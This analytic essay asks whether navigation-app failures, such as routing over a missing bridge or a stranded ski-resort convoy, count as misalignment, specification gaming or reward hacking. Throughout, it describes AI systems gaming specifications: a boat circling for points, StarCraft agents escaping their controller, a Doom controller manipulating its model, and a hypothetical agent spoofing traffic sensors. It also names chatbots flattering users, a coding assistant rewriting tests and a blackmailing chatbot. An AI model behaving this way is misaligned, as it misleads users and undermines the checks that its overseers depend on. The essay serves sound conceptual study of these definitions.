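DeepMind's 2020 post on specification gaming makes the best case for counting map errors as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward, so a false belief about the environment can misspecify the task as badly as a bad reward can. They apply this to a simulated robot that slid along the ground instead of walking. They trace the underlying problem to "a failure of abstraction" rather than to the simulator's bug, because the designers' simplified idea of the physics left out something the robot could use.

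Engineers also rely on simplified ideas when a system runs in a real city rather than a simulator. The post describes a hypothetical traffic system whose designers wrongly assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. A clever enough agent might find one. For instance, an agent tasked with minimising the delay that road sensors report might discover an input that makes them report no delay at all. The designers probably made the assumption without noticing it.

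Applied to a route planner, the argument runs like this:

1. Designers set a task partly through what they assume about the world.
2. If an assumption is false, the task they set differs from the task they meant.
3. A system can then do well at the task they set and fail at the one they meant.
4. The router's designers assumed that the map matched the roads, and at the bridge it didn't. The route over the gap therefore does well at a badly specified task.

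An experiment with the boat-racing video game CoastRunners supports the idea that a task depends on its surroundings. Researchers trained an agent on the game's score, which includes points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race but scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Finds A Way* that the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever on a course without the lagoon. They conclude that nobody can judge a reward function without also looking at the environment.

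The same is true of route planners. An objective of "fewest minutes" causes no illegal trips in a town where no shortcut is closed to cars, so its designers might use it for years before they notice that it doesn't rule out illegal routes.

### Who was mistaken, and when

The argument is weakest where it moves from the designers' assumption to the bridge. The sliding robot succeeded in the world it acted in, and so would an agent that fooled the traffic sensors. The car at the missing bridge fails because the router's own map is wrong. The designers may have had no opinion about that bridge, and one of them might even have known it was down.

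The timing differs too. Designers assume once, when they build the router, that the map is accurate enough to use. A data feed can change the record "this bridge is open" overnight, without any designer's involvement. If that record is part of the specification, a rising river that closes the bridge can make a sound specification faulty within an hour. "Specification" can be used this way, but it then covers everything the router needs to know about the roads.

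Some map errors begin with a designer's assumption. GraphHopper sent a user along a nonexistent road because its code didn't support the unusual label that marked the road as under construction. The assumption about labels was built into the code, so it could affect every road with the same label. The stored map was still wrong, but correcting only that road would have left any others wrong. The DeepMind argument is therefore useful for finding the source of a map error, even where it is a poor guide to whether the objective was at fault.

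Krakovna and colleagues ask whether designers could build agents that correct false assumptions instead of gaming them. A router could do something like this with the bridge. If several cars in a row turned round at the river, it could stop using the bridge until somebody checked it. This would not help with the street barred to through traffic, because cars get through it quickly and their trips would confirm the stored time.

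The post also contains a better example of a bad objective in navigation. Its imaginary traffic system might satisfy users by giving them useful directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. If an app were scored on how satisfied people are with their journeys, it could raise its score by steering them to a nearer restaurant. A perfect map would not prevent this and would help the app choose the restaurant.

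### When the repair decides the label

*AI Finds A Way*, which Krakovna co-wrote, separates flawed rewards from flawed environments more clearly than the 2020 post. It sorts 26 anecdotes into categories that the authors call somewhat overlapping, and lists CoastRunners under flawed rewards. In the flawed-environment cases, the objective may describe the desired outcome accurately, but a gap in the environment lets the agent reach it by unintended means.

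Dharna and colleagues sometimes look at how a problem was repaired to decide whether it was a flaw in the environment or reward hacking. In one project, researchers trained agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's own, fairly competent program then took over and won battles for them. The researchers changed the boundary so that this program couldn't intervene, so Dharna and colleagues count the case as a flaw in the environment. They say it would have counted as reward hacking if the researchers had penalised the agents for letting the program take over.

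Classifying a failure by what was changed to fix it is reasonable for laboratory anecdotes, because the researchers can change either the reward or the simulator. It doesn't work for a router, because an investigator needs the diagnosis to choose the repair. If a company responded to one missing closure by adding a 9-minute penalty to every bridge, a map error would be classified as a fault in the objective. The company also doesn't own the river or the bridge, so it can repair only its map of them.

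Two of the anecdotes about environments show why that difference matters. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained a controller to play inside the imitation. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imitated monsters from firing, and even made fireballs fade as they formed. These moves don't work in the real game, so Ha and Schmidhuber warned that a policy relying on them would fail there.

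Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, but withheld the capacitors that would normally set its timing. The algorithm produced a circuit that scored almost perfectly but wasn't an oscillator. The circuit used the tracks of its board as an aerial and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The test sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and the amplified signal looked steady enough over that time.

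*AI Finds A Way* lists both the radio circuit and the Doom controller under environmental weaknesses, but scoring each in its real setting separates them. The radio circuit earned its score on a real laboratory bench, so the fault was in what the test rewarded. The Doom controller did well only in an imitation of the game. When it is moved to the real game, it has the same fault as a route planner whose map is missing a road closure.

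Dharna and colleagues say that the Doom controller did what it was asked to do, which was to get a high score in the learned model. That fairly describes its training, since the researchers had set it that task, but nobody asks a router to find low totals on a map for their own sake. The controller could also read the learned model's internal state and learn movements that manipulated it, whereas a route search can't alter the map it reads.

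### Alignment as "trying"

Some alignment researchers prefer a much narrower definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who goes out to buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges is aligned but mistaken if he believes she wants apples. So is a friend who drives you towards a closed bridge that he thinks is open.

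The definition divides the problem of building good AI into motivation and competence. Its supporters argue that a well-motivated system will still make mistakes, but that these are much less likely to cause something like human extinction. More knowledge should also make such a system more useful, while a badly motivated one could use the same knowledge against its operator. Shah and colleagues similarly distinguish misalignment from mistakes.

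Critics reply that this division can hide urgent problems. A well-meaning AI might give people moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or give them power faster than their judgement can develop. Under the narrow definition, both would count as problems of competence, which sounds like something engineers will sort out later. The critics are right that motive and urgency are separate matters, and some defenders of the definition accept this. With route planners, for example, a map error was the most likely cause of the three deaths at the Ramganga, while an objective that sends drivers along back streets may only annoy residents.

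"Trying" is harder to define for a shortest-path search. A human assistant can wonder what his employer wants and ask her. A router has no representation of what the driver wants beyond her destination and a few settings, so strictly speaking it can't try to do what she wants. The definition's supporters accept that the concept of alignment fits very simple systems poorly.

"Trying" can also be used in a looser sense that doesn't require the router to have a mind. In that sense, a router is trying to arrive soon if correcting a travel time or a closure changes its route to one that really is quicker. It isn't trying to obey the law if adding a street ban to the map doesn't change its route. An investigator can check either claim by making that one change and rerunning the router.

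Experts disagree about whether AI systems have goals of their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 international experts, includes a risk category for AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. One participant objected that any harm comes from human values "imprinted into the model". Another was willing to say a system has a goal whenever it acts outside human intention, however the goal arose. A third comment described a system that had caused harm while working through a checklist of subtasks for a human's larger project, and counted the subtask as the AI's goal.

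A router has goals on the two more generous readings, but those goals may or may not conflict with the driver's. They don't conflict when the router sends the driver towards the fallen bridge, because its code is written to find a short trip to D and the driver wants one too.

### Incompetence that comes from a wrong goal

Some failures that look like ignorance may come from a wrong goal. Ozy Brennan, in *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim its weapons or interpret its camera footage. Or, if all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and all the civilians were bareheaded, it may have learned to shoot people in hats and shot the child for wearing one.

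Brennan, who uses "goal" as shorthand and makes no claim about an AI's inner life, thinks many familiar failures are like the hat. A chatbot makes up facts because its training rewarded guesses, which are sometimes right, but not "I don't know". It flatters its users because people rated flattering answers higher. A coding assistant that rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program has learned to make tests pass.

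Whether a system has the wrong goal or lacks ability matters in practice. A drone that can't aim kills only by chance, and is much safer than one that shoots everyone in a hat. Better aim would make the hat-shooting drone more dangerous. Someone who mistakes a wrong goal for a lack of ability will also underestimate what the system can do.

But the hat example is ambiguous in the same way as a route over a broken bridge. The drone might have the goal of shooting people in hats, or it might have the goal of shooting soldiers and falsely believe that everyone in a hat is a soldier. Either would get the child killed. To tell them apart, a tester could give the drone reliable information that the child is a civilian and leave the hat on. If the drone then held its fire, the fault was in its belief. Giving it this information is like correcting the bridge record, though a neural network may have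 no single record to correct.

At least one of Brennan's own examples involves a lack of knowledge. A coding assistant that is sincerely trying to help may not grasp that an app for teaching children to read shouldn't have written instructions. Under the narrow definition, that assistant is aligned but has made a mistake.

A reader commenting below the post asked why this account wouldn't make any departure from ideal behaviour an alignment problem, including bugs in old-fashioned software. The reader thought that alignment was worth studying because it named a new kind of risk, in which a machine behaves as if it were actively hostile, but that most of Brennan's examples weren't like that.

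The complaint about breadth is a good one. If invented facts, flattery and misunderstood instructions all count as misalignment, it is hard to see what would exclude a satnav with last year's map. But requiring hostility is too strict. The hat-shooting drone is not hostile to children, and a planner that counts only minutes is not hostile to the residents of the barred street. Both would keep doing the wrong thing even with every relevant fact, whereas correct facts would fix an ordinary map error.

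### Recent definitions

Papers and reports from 2025 and 2026 differ widely on where to draw the line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. Its example is an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail. The definition applies whatever the cause of the behaviour, so it covers a router that sends every driver to the same missing bridge, at least until somebody corrects the map.

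*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a mathematical definition that is just as wide. It says that reward hacking occurs when there is some situation *s* and action *a* for which

R̂(s, a) ≫ R\*(s, a)

where R̂ is the reward that the system uses and R\* is the true one. The paper has in mind rewards that designers write by hand or that a system learns from human feedback, and doesn't mention maps. But suppose that we treat a router's reward as the negative of its stored minutes. At the near bank of the river, crossing the bridge has a reward of −2 on the map and an infinitely bad one in reality, so the route over the gap is reward hacking.

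Taken literally, the definition doesn't require the system to do anything, so a false bridge that no route uses would satisfy it. The paper also defines a measure of misalignment, which averages the size of the difference between R̂ and R\* over what the system does. This measure ignores the unused bridge, but it would count snow that delays every route by 10 minutes, even though the router still chooses the best route.

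*MONA* (2025), a paper on a training method meant to reduce reward hacking, uses a narrower definition. It says that an agent hacks its reward when it gets a high reward in a way that the designer wouldn't want if she understood it, and it attributes this to a mismatch between her intentions and the reward as specified. If the router is rewarded for a short real journey, the bridge route isn't reward hacking because it gets no reward. The route down the barred street is reward hacking because it gets a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't endorse.

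*Follow the Norm* (2026), which studies the reasons language models give for their choices, uses a still narrower definition. In its experiments, behaviour counts as misalignment only if it breaks a norm, causes harm and comes with a self-interested justification from the system. A router gives no justifications, so nothing it does could qualify. The paper also notes that following a norm can cause harm, as when strict honesty leads a system to disclose private information.

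| Definition | Bridge wrongly listed as open | Barred street, correctly mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and colleagues, specification gaming in the wide sense | Yes, if the map is part of the task | Yes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, misalignment | Yes | Yes |
| *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reward hacking | Yes, if the reward comes from the map | Yes, if breaking the law costs enough |
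| *MONA*, reward hacking | No, if the reward is a short real journey | Yes |
| Failing to try to do what the operator wants | No | Yes, in the loose sense of "trying" |
| *Follow the Norm*, misalignment | No | No |

Some researchers exclude mistaken beliefs when they grade an AI's behaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studies what happens to a model's character when its training rewards misbehaviour. In one test, an AI agent can use an override code that prevents a person's rescue. A second AI reads the transcript and decides whether the agent deliberately let the person die. It is instructed to count the act as harmful only if the agent understood what the code would do. Its instructions include the line "A misunderstanding that leads to death is tragic but not murderous," so the act doesn't count if the agent thought the code would confirm the emergency dispatch.

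That rule suits a study of character, but it would be a bad way to decide whether to put the agent in charge of emergency calls, since the person dies either way. It also relies on transcripts, in which an agent's account of its reasons may be false or incomplete.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none. It warns that if people treat every bad outcome as evidence of misalignment, the term risks becoming "a catch-all explanation for failure", and it compares this to judging with hindsight in law. On the trip from O to D, a router with a sensible objective can send a driver into a river, while one with a faulty objective may send her down the barred street at three in the morning without harming anyone.

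### A traffic jam below a ski resort

In December 2021 a snowstorm closed highways around Lake Tahoe, and Google Maps allegedly guided travellers onto dangerous mountain shortcuts. The AI Incident Database files this case (*Incident 155*) and the Ramganga deaths under "lack of capability or robustness". It has a separate category for AI that pursues its own goals, so it does distinguish the two ideas. But software assigned the label in both cases, and "lack of capability" could describe a missing closure, a bad cost function or an app that can't detect snow.

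An invented case posted in an online discussion of misalignment is easier to diagnose because its author supplied the causes. In the example, a navigation company changes its app so that it favors routes with few turns slightly more, includes reported collisions in its traffic forecasts, steers drivers away from predicted congestion more aggressively, and shows fewer alternative routes.

On 14 January, seven collisions occur within half an hour on an icy road leading away from a ski resort. The app diverts drivers to a county road that gets little winter maintenance but is about 19 miles shorter than the next best route. Over two hours it sends 5,000 vehicles there. They form a 14-mile jam, many break down, and hundreds of people spend the night in the snow. The post then asks whether the software was misaligned.

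The app had a safeguard. It listed the county road's capacity as 400 vehicles an hour and was supposed to stop diverting traffic when the road was full. But it kept a separate count for each collision, so each of the seven could divert 400 vehicles an hour:

7 × 400 = 2,800 vehicles an hour

The road could take 800 vehicles in two hours, but 5,000 arrived. This was a world-model error, because the app's forecast of traffic on the road was false. The objective wasn't at fault, since the designers wanted to protect the road and had written a rule to do so. A programmer still has to fix the error in the code that does the counting. A single count for the road would have limited the diversion to 800 vehicles.

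The county road also had no phone reception, so the app could not detect the jam and kept sending cars. This is another world-model error. The missing data was unavoidable, but the designers chose to treat a road with no data as clear. Better reception would have helped less than counting the vehicles the app sent down the road. At 2,500 vehicles an hour, if the app had taken half an hour to detect the jam, it would already have sent 1,250 vehicles down a road that could take 200 in that time.

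The new preferences are easy to blame because they had just changed. The taste for fewer turns probably made no difference, since the county road was so much shorter than the alternative. Steering drivers away from congestion did harm only because the forecast was wrong. With a correct forecast, the same preference would have kept them off the county road. Showing fewer alternatives may have hidden the longer road from drivers who would have chosen it, but that is a fault of display, if it is a fault at all. The company could check the effect of each change by replaying the afternoon with only that change reversed.

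The objective may also have had a fault that the miscounting concealed. Even 400 cars an hour is a lot to send onto an icy road with little maintenance and no way to phone for help. If the map recorded those conditions and the cost function ignored them, correcting the count would have stranded fewer drivers, but still some. It is unclear from the description what the map contained.

DeepMind's wide sense of specification fits this case better than it fits the missing bridge. When they built the app, the designers assumed that limiting the diversions for each collision would protect the road and that silence meant traffic was moving. Both assumptions were false in general, not only on 14 January. Even so, the outcome wasn't gaming in the ordinary sense, because thousands of drivers got home late or not at all that night and the app therefore failed by its own measure.

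Another comment in the discussion asked instead whether the company had a poor "alignment posture". The company had tested its changes on historical and simulated traffic and on its users, but nobody had monitored the combined traffic from all diversions. That is a fair criticism of its testing, but it would be just as fair if every fault had been in the map.

### When a single word is harmless

A regulator counting people stranded by navigation apps can group all of these failures together. So can a company deciding whether to withdraw an app immediately, because drivers are in danger whatever the cause. The wide sense is also useful before a product's release, when engineers are listing their assumptions.

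Using one word for both kinds of failure is misleading when somebody uses a past failure to predict what a more capable system would do. If a router's map became perfect, the router would stop sending cars over fallen bridges, but it would still use barred streets, and would use them more often if the old map had left some of them out. A route over a fallen bridge is therefore poor evidence that greater knowledge will make AI systems pursue bad goals more effectively. It is much better evidence for the worry that people will trust a system whose information is out of date. Better search differs from better knowledge because it finds false shortcuts in the map as readily as loopholes in the objective.

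Anyone who presents a routing failure as misalignment should therefore be able to say what the router would have done with a correct map. Nobody outside the company can say this for most of the crashes in the news, because the route and the map record are missing. A better navigation example is the satnav that added turns and stops to save 40 feet, because a more accurate map would have produced the same route.
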